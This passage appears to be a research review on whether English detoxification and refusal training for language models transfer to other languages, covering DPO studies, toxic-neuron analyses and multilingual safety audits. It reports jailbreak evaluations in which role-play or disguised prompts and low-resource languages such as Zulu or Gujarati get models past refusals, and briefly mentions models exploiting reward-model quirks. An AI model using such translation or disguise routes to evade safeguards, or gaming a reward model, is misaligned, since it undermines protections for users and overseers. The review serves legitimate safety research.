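The researchers also gave BLOOM 7.1B three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. No score changed by more than 0.7 points. The MMLU result is not very informative, because the model had little ability to lose. It scored only 27% to 29% before training, and guessing on the four-option questions gives 25%. The result on HellaSwag, where the model started between 33% and 50%, is better evidence that training did no general damage.

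These tests cannot show whether the model still writes in the user's language. A model that answered every Korean prompt with polite English would get a very good toxicity score, and Li and colleagues do not describe filtering out continuations in the wrong language.

### A second study, with instruction-tuned models

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) looked for this problem in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They studied stereotypes and toxicity across 20 languages, with toxicity prompts for 17 of them. They began with seven instruction-tuned models and measured the language consistency of each, which is the share of its responses written in the language of the prompt. Each model continued about 1,000 inoffensive sentences per language, adding up to 100 tokens to each. A continuation counted as consistent only if all of its sentences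 were in the right language.

Before training, Llama 3 Instruct kept to the language of non-English prompts in only 15% of cases, Mistral in 31% and the smaller of two Gemma models in 54%. The researchers excluded these three models and trained the other four. They used the same English pairs, toxicity prompts and scoring service as Li and colleagues, and trained adapters with largely the same settings, but went through the pairs only once.

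The next table gives expected maximum toxicity, the average toxicity score of the most toxic continuation for each prompt, across the 16 languages other than English. The researchers calculated it twice, once from all continuations and once from only those in the language of the prompt.

| Model | All continuations, before and after DPO | Prompt's language only, before and after DPO | Language consistency before | Effect of DPO on consistency |
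|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.550, 0.323 | 0.541, 0.318 | 72% | no fall |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.480, 0.292 | 0.472, 0.284 | 75% | no fall |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.551, 0.367 | 0.539, 0.341 | 81% | fell |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 0.495, 0.456 | 0.481, 0.442 | 83% | no fall reported |

The paper's comparison swaps the two starting values for Gemma. This looks like a mistake, because its main results give 0.481 as the score for continuations in the prompt's language.

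Toxicity fell by about 40% in three of the models and by 8% in Gemma. The changes in English looked similar to those in other languages. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, by contrast, refusal of malicious requests improved far more in English than in any other language.

Both groups trained Aya 23, so their results for that model can be compared. Before training, Li and colleagues report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.559, averaged over 17 languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues report English separately, at 0.742, and including it with the other 16 languages brings their average to 0.561. After training, the scores were 0.303 in the first study and 0.323, without English, in the second. This is a close replication by independent researchers, although both groups used the same training pairs, prompts and scoring service, Perspective. If Perspective scores some kind of text incorrectly,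 the error will affect both studies.

The second study started from models already trained to follow instructions, some of which had also had safety training (multilingual, in the case of Aya Expanse). English pairs may have strengthened behavior that such models already had in other languages. Two readers examined samples of the output and found that the original models often treated an abusive opening as a quotation or a headline and continued it as a news report. The models trained with DPO did the same, sometimes attributing the words to an imagined suspect. The first study gives clearer evidence that English examples alone were responsible, because earlier safety training cannot explain its results for mGPT, BLOOM and the Llama base models.

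### Replies in the wrong language

Neplenbroek and colleagues warn that detoxification in English often makes models worse at writing in other languages. In their example, Llama 3.1 Instruct continued a German prompt with toxic German text before the training and with harmless English text afterwards. The English reply is less offensive but may be useless to a German user.

The paper's general warning covers both debiasing (training against stereotypes) and detoxification, with either supervised training or DPO. The results for detoxification with DPO alone are more mixed. Language consistency fell in Llama 3.1 Instruct, but the paper shows the size of the drop only in a plot. Consistency did not fall in the two Aya models, though their toxicity fell by as much as Llama's or more. The researchers also trained base versions of some models, and report a large loss of consistency in Gemma 2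 9B after the training that most reduced bias and toxicity. English detoxification can therefore push a model towards answering in English, but a model can also become much less toxic without losing language consistency.

The Aya developers deliberately trained their models on 23 languages, which may have made the models more stable. But Llama 3.1 Instruct was also instruction-tuned in eight languages, and it was more consistent than either Aya model at the start. With only four models, it is hard to say which property protects against the loss.

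To stop English continuations from counting as successes, Neplenbroek and colleagues based their main toxicity scores only on continuations in the language of the prompt. This made little difference. Aya 23's toxicity fell by 0.223 on this measure and by 0.227 when every continuation counted. They explain that the most toxic continuations are usually in the language of the prompt. Expected maximum toxicity depends on the worst continuation, so one abusive continuation in German can give a prompt a high score even if the other 24 are in polite English.

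The missing language check is therefore unlikely to explain Li and colleagues' result for Aya-23. This is less certain for their other models. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Llama 3, as a base model, kept to the prompt's language in only 59% of cases, but they did not go on to train it. Neither study measured the language consistency of mGPT, which had the largest fall in toxicity.

Excluding English replies can also introduce a small error. If ten of a model's 25 continuations are in English, the score depends on the most toxic of the remaining 15, which will on average be less toxic than the most toxic of all 25. A model that switches to English more often after training will therefore look less toxic even if its text is no less toxic. This may be why toxicity in Llama 3.1 Instruct fell by 0.198 with the language check and by 0.184 without it, though this difference is small compared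 with the overall improvement.

Detoxification also made the models less fluent. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured fluency on the inoffensive sentences, where abuse is not the natural continuation, and still found a loss in both Aya models, so abusive prompts cannot account for all of the loss. The two studies disagree on how detoxification affected the variety of the continuations. Variety increased in the second study, which counted only words that were not already in the prompt, and only continuations in the right language.

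### Supervised training gave worse results

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model text to imitate but, unlike DPO, no text to avoid. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried it with two sets of English examples, one of about 95,000 news-site comments that few annotators had found toxic and one of the harmless continuations from the DPO pairs. Training on either set made all four models more toxic outside English. Aya Expanse's toxicity score rose from 0.472 to 0.534 with the harmless continuations alone, while DPO on the full pairs lowered it to 0.284.

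The toxic examples may therefore be essential, because they show the model what to avoid. But the supervised runs also used a learning rate 30 times higher than the DPO runs, which could have weakened the models' earlier safety training. The sample outputs partly fit this idea, since models trained on the harmless continuations produced the most explicit abuse, while models trained with DPO still tended to turn an abusive opening into a quotation. Supervised training also made all the models less consistent in their language and worse at answering questions.

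Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, compared many more training languages. They fine-tuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one language, asked them to complete toxic sentences in every language, and used Perspective to measure the average toxicity of the completions. The first version of the paper reports 504 experimental settings in nine languages, and a revised version reports 392 in seven. Two of the original nine, Amharic and Ukrainian, are not among the 17 languages that Neplenbroek and colleagues list for Perspective.

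They conclude that detoxification transfers best between languages that have similar scripts and similar shares of the pretraining text. The detailed results for Aya Expanse in the first version do not fit this well:

- Training on Spanish lowered average toxicity by about 10 points, from 22%. It reduced toxicity by 16 points in Hindi and 11 in Arabic, which have different scripts, but by only 8 in Spanish itself.
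- Training on German lowered the average by 9 points.
- Training on English raised the average by 2 points. Toxicity fell by 2 points in English and 3 in Hindi, but rose by 13 in Chinese.
- Training on Hindi raised the average by 8 points, although the researchers say that Indo-European languages, which include Hindi, transfer better than others.

The results do not divide clearly between high- and low-resource languages either. Chinese has far more text available than Amharic, but training on Chinese raised average toxicity by 7 points, while training on Amharic lowered it by 1. The Amharic result is doubtful because of the scoring problem, and the change is close to zero anyway.

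The first version of the paper groups English with Spanish and German as languages whose training data worked well, and reports that English training reduced toxicity by 2.76 points in Aya 23. In the revised version, however, English training raised average toxicity in both Aya models. The English sentences barely reduced toxicity in English, at least in Aya Expanse, so there was almost no improvement to carry over to other languages, and the result does not show that transfer failed. Beniwal and colleagues chose supervised training partly to see what could be done with little data, and they list DPO among the more advanced methods they did not try. Their findings are consistent with the poor results that Neplenbroek and colleagues got from supervised training, and do not contradict the success of DPO.

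### Rewriting toxic sentences

Some researchers use "detoxification" for a different task, in which a model must rewrite a toxic sentence politely without changing its meaning. For example, an insulting comment about a referee's decision should become a plain complaint about the decision. A harmless remark about the weather would be an acceptable continuation in the experiments described so far, but it would fail here because it loses the original meaning.

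*Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2023) studied how to detoxify text in English or Russian using training pairs from the other language. Each pair contained a toxic sentence and a neutral version of it, and there were nearly 19,000 pairs in English and about 5,000 in Russian. The automatic score multiplies ratings for politeness, preserved meaning and fluency, so a rewrite that fails on any of them scores zero.

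Later researchers cite the work of Dementieva and colleagues for opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that zero-shot transfer is limited with supervised training of models such as M2M100, a translation model. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite it as evidence that detoxification can transfer from English to other languages. The second description fits the paper's own conclusion better, because Dementieva and colleagues present their results as promising and contrast them with an earlier failure.

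Moskovskiy and colleagues reported that failure in *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* (2022), which tested whether multilingual models could rewrite text in a language without training in that language. According to Dementieva and colleagues, a model trained on the task in English could not do it in Russian, and a model trained in Russian could not do it in English. This earlier study is a better source for the claim that transfer is limited.

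The disagreement arises largely because "transfer" covers several methods in the 2023 paper:

- One method translates a Russian sentence into English, rewrites it there and translates it back.
- Another translates the English training pairs into Russian and trains a model on them. A variant adds exercises in translation and paraphrasing.
- A third trains an adapter inside a multilingual model on English pairs alone and then gives the model Russian sentences.

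Only the adapter method tests whether English detoxification examples change how a model handles Russian. The first method would work even if the model knew no Russian, and the second supplies Russian examples, so success with translation is not evidence of the kind of transfer that Li and colleagues found. M2M100 was one of two models the researchers used with the adapter, so the description by Li and colleagues may apply to that part of the work, but it does not describe the whole paper.

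Neither rewriting study used DPO or asked a model to continue a text, so the poor result of 2022 doesn't conflict with the large reductions of 2024. But it suggests that "detoxification transfers across languages" is too broad a claim, because at least one detoxification task failed to transfer under one kind of training.

### Languages in which the effect is established

The evidence for transfer is strong for DPO and text continuation. Nine models became less toxic outside English after training on English preference pairs, though the change in Gemma was small. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The 16 other languages are Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish.

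The size of the effect varied across these languages. In mGPT, expected maximum toxicity fell by the largest percentage in Romance and Germanic languages, including Dutch, while Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Czech were among the languages where it fell least. Neplenbroek and colleagues also found good transfer to French, Portuguese, German and Swedish, but poor transfer to Dutch. Both groups relate such differences to how much text in each language the models were trained on. Li and colleagues also relate them to how similarly a model represents each language and English.

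Perspective may also be less reliable in some languages than in others. Before Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their four models, Perspective scored all of them as more toxic in English than in other languages. The models may really have been more abusive in English, or Perspective may detect more of the abuse in English. Li and colleagues did not examine how far training reduced insults specific to one culture. An insult that only Korean speakers would recognize could be missing from the English training pairs, and Perspective could also fail to detect it.

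These experiments provide no evidence either way for low-resource languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Zulu, which Perspective does not cover. Prompts exist for some languages that neither group tested. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, by Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, reports that RTP-LX covers 28 languages, 11 more than either group used. The survey, which cites work from as late as 2026, also says that how well preference tuning transfers varies with a language's resources, but it bases this on the same two studies. The weaker results in Hindi and Korean suggest that English detoxification would help less in Hausa or Zulu, but testing this would require people or software able to recognize toxic text in those languages.

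## The view that the tasks differ

Detoxification may transfer better than refusal because it requires a simpler change in the model. The best evidence for this view comes from Li and colleagues' analysis of mGPT, the smallest model they trained. They looked for the components that produce toxic text and found that the same ones were active in many languages.

### How a neuron makes a word more likely

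A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps an internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that state. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part is a feed-forward network, whose output is a sum:

$$
\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,v_j,\qquad a_j=g(k_j\cdot x)
$$

Here $x$ is the state that enters the network, and each $j$ stands for one neuron. mGPT has 8,192 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or 196,608 in all. The key vector $k_j$ is the pattern that the neuron detects, and its dot product with $x$ is large when the state contains that pattern. The function $g$ turns this product into the neuron's activation $a_j$, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing most negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_j$, scaled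 by $a_j$, to the state.

A value vector can make particular words more likely. After the last layer, the model scores each token $w$ by taking the dot product of the final state with the token's vector $u_w$. The exponential of this score is the token's weight, and the model rescales the weights into probabilities. If we ignore its effect on later layers, neuron $j$, with activation $a_j$ and value vector $v_j$, multiplies the weight of token $w$ by $\exp(a_j\,u_w\cdot v_j)$. Suppose $u_w\cdot v_j$ is 0.5 for some insult. The neuron then multiplies the insult's weight by about 2.7 when its activation is 2, but by only about 1.1 when its activation is 0.2.

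The same calculation applies to every token in the vocabulary, whatever its language. If the vectors for an English insult and a Korean insult both point roughly the same way as $v_j$, one neuron promotes both words, and lowering its activation makes both less likely.

### Thirty-six neurons in mGPT

To find such neurons, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal state. They took about 160,000 English comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, averaged mGPT's last-layer state over each comment, and trained the probe to predict the label from that average. It correctly classified 94.3% of the comments held back for testing. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only about one comment in ten was toxic. A classifier that called every comment non-toxic would have been right about 90% of the time.

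The trained probe is a vector that points in the direction of toxicity. The researchers compared it with all the value vectors in mGPT and kept the 100 closest to it in direction. They gave the model English prompts from RTP-LX and measured the activations of the 100 corresponding neurons over the next 20 tokens. Only 36 had a positive average activation, and the researchers treated these as the actual sources of toxic text.

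Many of the 36 value vectors promote related words in several languages. Five promote sexual vocabulary, including English, Russian and Arabic words, and another promotes words for propaganda, corruption and fraud. But Li and colleagues could not name a toxic theme for 16 of the 36, some of which promote only word endings or capital letters. Some of the themes they did name, such as exclamations and legislation, are not toxic.

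They then changed the activations directly, without training. Subtracting a fixed amount from the activations of all 36 neurons lowered the average toxicity score across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual vocabulary made the model continue harmless openings in English, Chinese, French and Spanish with obscene text. The 36 neurons make up less than 0.02% of the total, so the experiment is strong evidence that mGPT produces toxic text partly through neurons that its languages share.

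The evidence would be even stronger with a control, but the paper does not report what happens when the same amount is subtracted from 36 other neurons. It also does not report how fluent the text remained. A large enough disturbance could lower toxicity by making the output incoherent. The method also cannot find neurons that contribute only to Korean insults or only to Hindi ones, because the researchers chose neurons with an English probe and English prompts.

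Finally, Li and colleagues measured the 36 activations before and after DPO on English pairs. Before training, the neurons were active on toxic prompts in many languages, which suggests that their key vectors detect something those prompts have in common. After training, their average activation was lower in every language. The researchers call the combination of shared key vectors and shared value vectors "dual multilinguality". It gives a clear account of transfer:

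- The English pairs penalise toxic English continuations.
- Training makes those continuations less likely by turning down the neurons that promote them.
- The same neurons promote toxic Korean words after a toxic Korean opening, so those words become less likely too.

The account also implies that transfer should be strongest in languages that a model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues found this pattern in mGPT and three other models, but they ran the neuron experiments only on mGPT.

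### How much of DPO's effect these neurons explain

The method comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied GPT-2 medium, an older and smaller model, in English. On prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Subtracting the probe's vector from the state in the last layer instead lowered it to 0.245, so a single direction accounts for much of the toxicity in GPT-2's output.

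Training barely changed the model's weights, and the value vectors that promote toxic words remained, but they were activated less often. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers consistently shifted the model's internal state, so that it matched the key vectors of the toxic neurons less closely. Lee and colleagues describe DPO as learning an offset that bypasses these neurons without removing them.

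Lee and colleagues created the training pairs that Li and colleagues reused. In each pair, the preferred continuation is GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one is text that GPT-2 produced while Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe to steer it towards toxicity. The two continuations therefore differ mainly in toxicity, as measured by the probe. A refusal and a harmful answer usually also differ in length, opening words and subject, so a model trained on refusal pairs has more unintended differences it could learn. Detoxification may owe some of its success to unusually clean training data rather than to the task itself.

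Later work suggests that DPO depends much less on a few toxic neurons than Lee and colleagues thought. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* by activation patching. They changed only the activations of chosen neurons in the original model, setting them to their average values after DPO. If those neurons were responsible for DPO's effect, patching them should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO did.

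| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four large groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons with value vectors closest to the toxicity probe accounted for at most a quarter of the effect. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons moved the state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved it away from toxicity into four groups, by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive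 or negative before training. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two.

This does not contradict the mGPT experiment, because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues showed that turning down 36 neurons is enough to make mGPT much less toxic. They chose how far to turn the neurons down, so the experiment cannot show that DPO reduces toxicity in the same way. The drop in these neurons' activations after DPO fits their account, but it would also occur if the neurons were a small part of a much wider shift. Measuring how much of DPO's effect in mGPT these neurons explain would require patching them at their post-DPO values in each language.

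A wider shift could still transfer. *MetaSteer* (2026), following Raina and colleagues (2025), treats DPO as adding roughly the same vector to the model's final state after every prompt. For a single choice between two next tokens, the difference in their log-probabilities equals the dot product of the final state with $u_{+}-u_{-}$, where $u_{+}$ is the preferred token's vector and $u_{-}$ is the rejected token's. Moving the state along $u_{+}-u_{-}$ is the most direct way to favour the preferred token. Extending this from one choice to a constant shift for all prompts is an approximation. To the extent that it holds, a shift learned from English text also applies to Korean text, and it will reduce Korean insults if their vectors lie near those of English insults.

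### Toxic words and harmful intentions

This explains why detoxification transfers, but not why refusal should not, because Li and colleagues never looked for the neurons behind refusal. A model might also detect harmful requests with neurons that work in many languages, and then English refusal training should carry over in the same way. Researchers examine whether this happens by studying refusal directions, a measure of a model's internal refusal signal. The reasons for expecting refusal to transfer less well are inferred from what the tasks require, and none of the studies of mGPT or GPT-2 tests them.

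The most natural reason to think the tasks differ is that toxicity shows in the words a model writes, while the harm in a request often has to be inferred. In detoxification, an insult is itself the failure, and training can prevent it by making certain words less likely. A plan for fraud might contain only ordinary words such as "bank", "visit" and "signature". To refuse, the model must work out what the user wants to do, and it may be worse at understanding intentions in Hausa than at recognizing swear words in Spanish.

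The best reply to this argument comes from the mGPT results. A toxic neuron becomes active only if its key vector matches the text so far, so the model must already detect something about a hostile opening in Korean or Arabic before it writes a word. This detection works across languages and is not limited to insults. Two of the 36 value vectors promote words connected with crime and destruction, including words for poison and murder, in several languages. Detecting such topics is much less than understanding a request, but many malicious requests name a weapon, a drug or a crime, and a model could use this shared knowledge to recognize them.

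The two tasks also use different kinds of test prompts. Some RTP-LX prompts contain toxic words, which may strongly activate the toxic neurons and give training obvious activity to reduce. A request for help with fraud can be polite. If transfer depends on overt signs of harm in the prompt, detoxification has an advantage because of how researchers test it.

But most of the RTP-LX prompts contain no toxic words, and the models learned from neutral encyclopedia prompts, so training did not require hostile ones. Malicious requests in the usual tests are also often blunt. Li and colleagues report a single average across prompts with and without toxic words. Comparing the two groups would show how much toxic wording matters.

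*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether transfer depends on the kind of harm. Its test, CompositeHarm, combines 140 English prompts that use role play or disguised wording to trick a model and 140 that describe harms in realistic situations, such as hate speech and misinformation. The researchers translated the prompts into five Indian languages, had student reviewers correct the translations, and tested three finished models: GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 32B. Another Llama model judged whether each reply refused the request and whether it was harmful. The last column below is 100% minus the refusal and harm rates.

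| Language | Refused | Attack success rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Shukla and colleagues conclude that when the language changes, safety fails faster on the trick prompts than on the realistic ones. If this is right, it counts somewhat against the idea that recognizing harmful intent is what fails to transfer, because the realistic prompts depend on meaning. But a model also has to work out what the user wants from a disguised request, so the finding isn't decisive.

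However, the published figures cannot support the conclusion, because the paper gives no separate rates for the two kinds of prompt. It also reports that the realistic prompts contributed very little to either rate and mostly led to confused or off-topic replies. This may be because they came from a collection built for models that take images as well as text. If few replies to these prompts ever counted as harmful, their attack success rate could not have risen steeply in any language.

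The paper also claims that far fewer replies fall outside both categories in English than in the Indian languages, but its figures show 56% in both English and Gujarati. The models also refused slightly more often in Hindi and Marathi than in English. The "collapse" in refusals that the researchers describe appears when they replace their own English refusal rate with 82.7%, a figure from another study.

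The evidence does support a rise in attack success from under 5% in English to about 22% in Gujarati and Kannada. Much of the rise comes from Llama 3, whose rate was above 45% in both languages. The three models differ greatly in how well their safety carries over to these languages, but this audit, like others, does not establish which languages their safety training covered.

### Suppressing text and producing a refusal

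A model can avoid toxic text without writing anything in particular, but to refuse a request it has to begin a specific kind of reply instead of the answer its instruction tuning taught it to give. Training on English pairs may make "Sorry" more likely as the first word of a reply, but this carries over to Hausa only if the words that open a Hausa refusal become more likely too.

The idea that DPO acts as a nearly constant shift strengthens this argument. A shift away from insults can safely apply to every prompt, but a constant shift towards refusing would make a model decline harmless requests, such as how to boil an egg. Unlike detoxification, refusal therefore requires a useful model to learn when to refuse, and to apply that condition in a new language before it can reply correctly there. If a model recognized 80% of harmful requests in some language and refused 70% of those, it would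 refuse only 56% of the harmful requests in that language.

This is probably the best case for a real difference between the tasks, but common tests of refusal do not require as much. A model can lower its attack success rate by becoming vague or changing the subject, just as in detoxification. Training sets may not require it either. A model that refused everything in every language would perfectly satisfy the pairs that Krasnodębska and colleagues built, because they include no innocent requests. If an experiment neither trains nor tests for this requirement, the difficulty of transferring it cannot explain a failure.

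Yang and colleagues also complicate the claim that detoxification only suppresses. About half of the neurons that reduced toxicity in their models have value vectors pointing away from toxic words, and DPO raised the activations of these "anti-toxic" neurons while lowering those of others. Toxic words still become less likely in the output, so the difference in behaviour remains. The researchers expect to find the same four groups of neurons when DPO trains other behaviour with two clear alternatives, such as avoiding misinformation, but they have not tested this, and their experiments used only English.

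### Preference tuning outside safety

Preference tuning for summaries can transfer successfully between languages, even though a good summary is a very particular response. This counts against the view that only suppression transfers well. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human ratings of summaries in one language and used it to improve summaries in another. They tested English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and did the same for open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. In the best cases, people preferred the resulting responses to those of the model without this tuning more than 70% of the time.

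Wu and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best of several summaries and another language model to judge the results. Across the 30 pairs of different languages, the average win rate was 58.8%, where 50% would mean no improvement. Translating the ratings into the target language and training a reward model on the translations gave 57.5%. Sometimes a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a model can exploit quirks of a reward model more easily when both use the same language.

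This is the best objection to the argument from suppression, but it concerns the transfer of judgement. An English reward model could tell good Spanish summaries from bad ones. The language model had already learned to summarize from Spanish examples, and the reinforcement learning runs trained it further on Spanish documents. In the dialogue experiments, the language model's weights did not change, because the reward model only chose among responses the language model had already written. Li and colleagues tested a more demanding kind of transfer, because their models received no safety examples outside English and had to change their own behaviour.

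The judgement may also have been simpler than it looks. Wu and colleagues found that a formula based only on which words a summary contained accounted for about 63% to 65% of the variation in the reward models' scores. This result is compatible with the idea that signals in individual words transfer between languages most easily. All six languages also have far more text available than Hausa or Igbo, so the experiment provides little evidence about the languages in which refusal was weakest.

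Open-ended chat allows a closer comparison. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23 8B on preferences for 50,000 English prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with the original model's. In languages absent from the training data, the best English-only version won 46.3% of the comparisons. Because ties were allowed, a rate below 50% can still mean more wins than losses, and the researchers count this as an improvement. When they spread the same number of prompts over five languages, the win rate in the remaining languages rose to 54.9%.

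English detoxification also worked well in Aya 23, so a poor command of other languages is unlikely to be the main reason for the modest gain in chat. This supports the view that some goals transfer better than others. But the extra languages, besides adding variety, also taught the model to avoid the style of a bad translation, which English pairs could not do. Outside English, most pairs set a natural response against a machine-translated one, and the reward model ranked the translation lower 91% of the time.

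Training method mattered about as much as the choice of languages. In languages left out of training, Dang and colleagues got win rates up to 8.3 points higher with an online method than with DPO. In the online method, the model generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. A weak result for one task under one method may therefore underestimate how well that task can transfer.

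The worst result, which Li and colleagues cite from Ivison and colleagues (2023), is the drop in question-answering performance outside English. A plausible reason is that a correct answer depends on knowledge and on reading the question accurately, and a preference for better-written English responses provides neither. Like question answering, refusal requires the model to understand the request, but it does not require the model to know the answer, so the two tasks are only partly comparable.

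Progress is also harder to measure in chat than in detoxification. *CroCo* (2026) reports tuning two models with DPO on preference pairs in several languages. With the main judge, both models improved in all seven languages tested, but when the researchers used another language model, Magistral, as the judge, only English seemed to benefit. Dang and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to judge their chat results, so the modest transfer they found may partly reflect how well it can compare answers in each language.

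## The view that languages and experimental conditions explain the contrast

None of the studies from 2023 and 2024 gave one model both kinds of English training and then tested both tasks in the same languages. The researchers who found weak refusal and those who found strong detoxification worked with largely different languages and used different models, data and training methods. The contrast might disappear in a like-for-like comparison.

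Two groups of researchers have defended the part of this argument that concerns languages. Shen and colleagues attribute weak refusal to a shortage of pretraining text, and Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the amount of pretraining text best explains why detoxification works better in some languages than in others. Neither group extends the argument to experimental conditions in general. That wider argument has to be pieced together from details in several papers, none of which argues for it as a whole.

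### Which languages each study tested

The studies define resource levels differently, so comparing their coverage requires a common scale. Deng and colleagues go by a language's share of Common Crawl, while Yong and colleagues use a classification that also considers how much labelled data a language has. Yong and colleagues count Hindi and Arabic as high-resource and Bengali as mid-resource, and Deng and colleagues place each one level lower.

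The table follows the Common Crawl scale. Languages that Deng and colleagues did not classify keep the level given by the study that tested them. Czech and Polish are in the middle column because Li and colleagues describe the languages in their study only as high- and mid-resource. The table omits English and the audit by Wang and colleagues, which mixed the two tasks.

| Task and study | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
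|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, audit by Deng and colleagues | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Javanese, Swahili |
| Refusal, audit by Yong and colleagues | Chinese, Italian | Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Thai, Ukrainian | Bengali, Guarani, Hmong, Scots Gaelic, Zulu |
| Refusal, audit by Shen and colleagues | Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish | none | Armenian, Hausa, Igbo, Javanese, Kamba, Luo, Maori, Mongolian, Urdu |
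| Refusal, English-only training by Shen and colleagues | Chinese, French, Portuguese, Spanish | none | Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian, Urdu |
| Detoxification, English-only DPO by Li and colleagues and by Neplenbroek and colleagues | Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean, Polish, Swedish | none |

The rows for training experiments have two empty cells because nobody had tested English-only detoxification by DPO in a low-resource language or English-only refusal training in a medium-resource one. Besides English, the two sets of training experiments share only Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish.

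The audits found much less compliance with malicious requests in the languages that the detoxification studies covered. When the researchers sent plain translated requests, with no added text designed to defeat refusals, GPT-4's highest compliance rate in those languages was 6.5%, in Hindi. The rates that made refusal look fragile, such as 53% in Zulu, came from languages in which nobody had measured detoxification. Detoxification might also have failed in Zulu if Li and colleagues had been able to test it.

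This is a good reason not to compare GPT-4's results in Zulu with mGPT's in Spanish, but it doesn't explain the results for the four shared languages, where English-only refusal training also had little effect.

### Pretraining as a common cause

Shen and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 had probably seen too little text in languages such as Kamba during pretraining to learn from safety examples in them. The base model had similar harmful rates in both groups of languages, and the gap opened only during safety training. An uneven supply of safety examples could not have caused the gap, because it also appeared when the model trained on the same examples in all ten languages. Training on Kamba did not help even in Kamba. Poor machine translation could also have kept the model from learning from the safety examples.

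The model's ability to follow instructions supports this view more directly. Before any safety training, Llama 2 gave relevant replies to 33.0% of requests in the high-resource languages and 24.8% in the low-resource ones, so this gap must have arisen in pretraining. The gap was much wider in Llama 2 Chat, though this may be partly due to the mixture of languages in Meta's training data, which Meta has not disclosed.

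Shen and colleagues also tried to test the explanation with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. They gave both models the same supervised safety training in ten languages. The harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2% for ALMA and 70.6% for Llama 2. In high-resource languages it was 55.0% and 57.4%.

They take this as evidence that multilingual pretraining helps. But both groups improved by 2.4 points, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. If a shortage of text caused the gap, extra text in the low-resource languages should have narrowed it. The paper does not report how much Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or Urdu text ALMA was trained on, so the test is weak evidence either way.

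### Sentence retrieval as a predictor of detoxification

Li and colleagues offer a more precise account of how pretraining might matter. If detoxification works through shared neurons, it should transfer best to languages that the model represents much as it represents English. They estimated this similarity by bilingual sentence retrieval, which works as follows:

1. Take 200 toxic prompts that exist in English and in all the other languages.
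2. Run the model on every prompt and record a vector for the whole sentence at each layer.
3. For each Korean prompt, find the English prompt with the most similar vector.
4. Count a success if that English prompt is the translation of the Korean one.
5. Calculate the share of successes at each layer and average it over all layers.

For a language $X$, the result is

$$
A_X=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,i=\arg\max_{j}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(h^{\ell}_{X,i},\,h^{\ell}_{\mathrm{en},j}\big)\Big]
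$$

where $L$ is the number of layers (24 in mGPT), $n$ is the number of prompts (200), and $h^{\ell}_{X,i}$ is the vector for prompt $i$ in language $X$ at layer $\ell$. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two vectors are, and the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5%.

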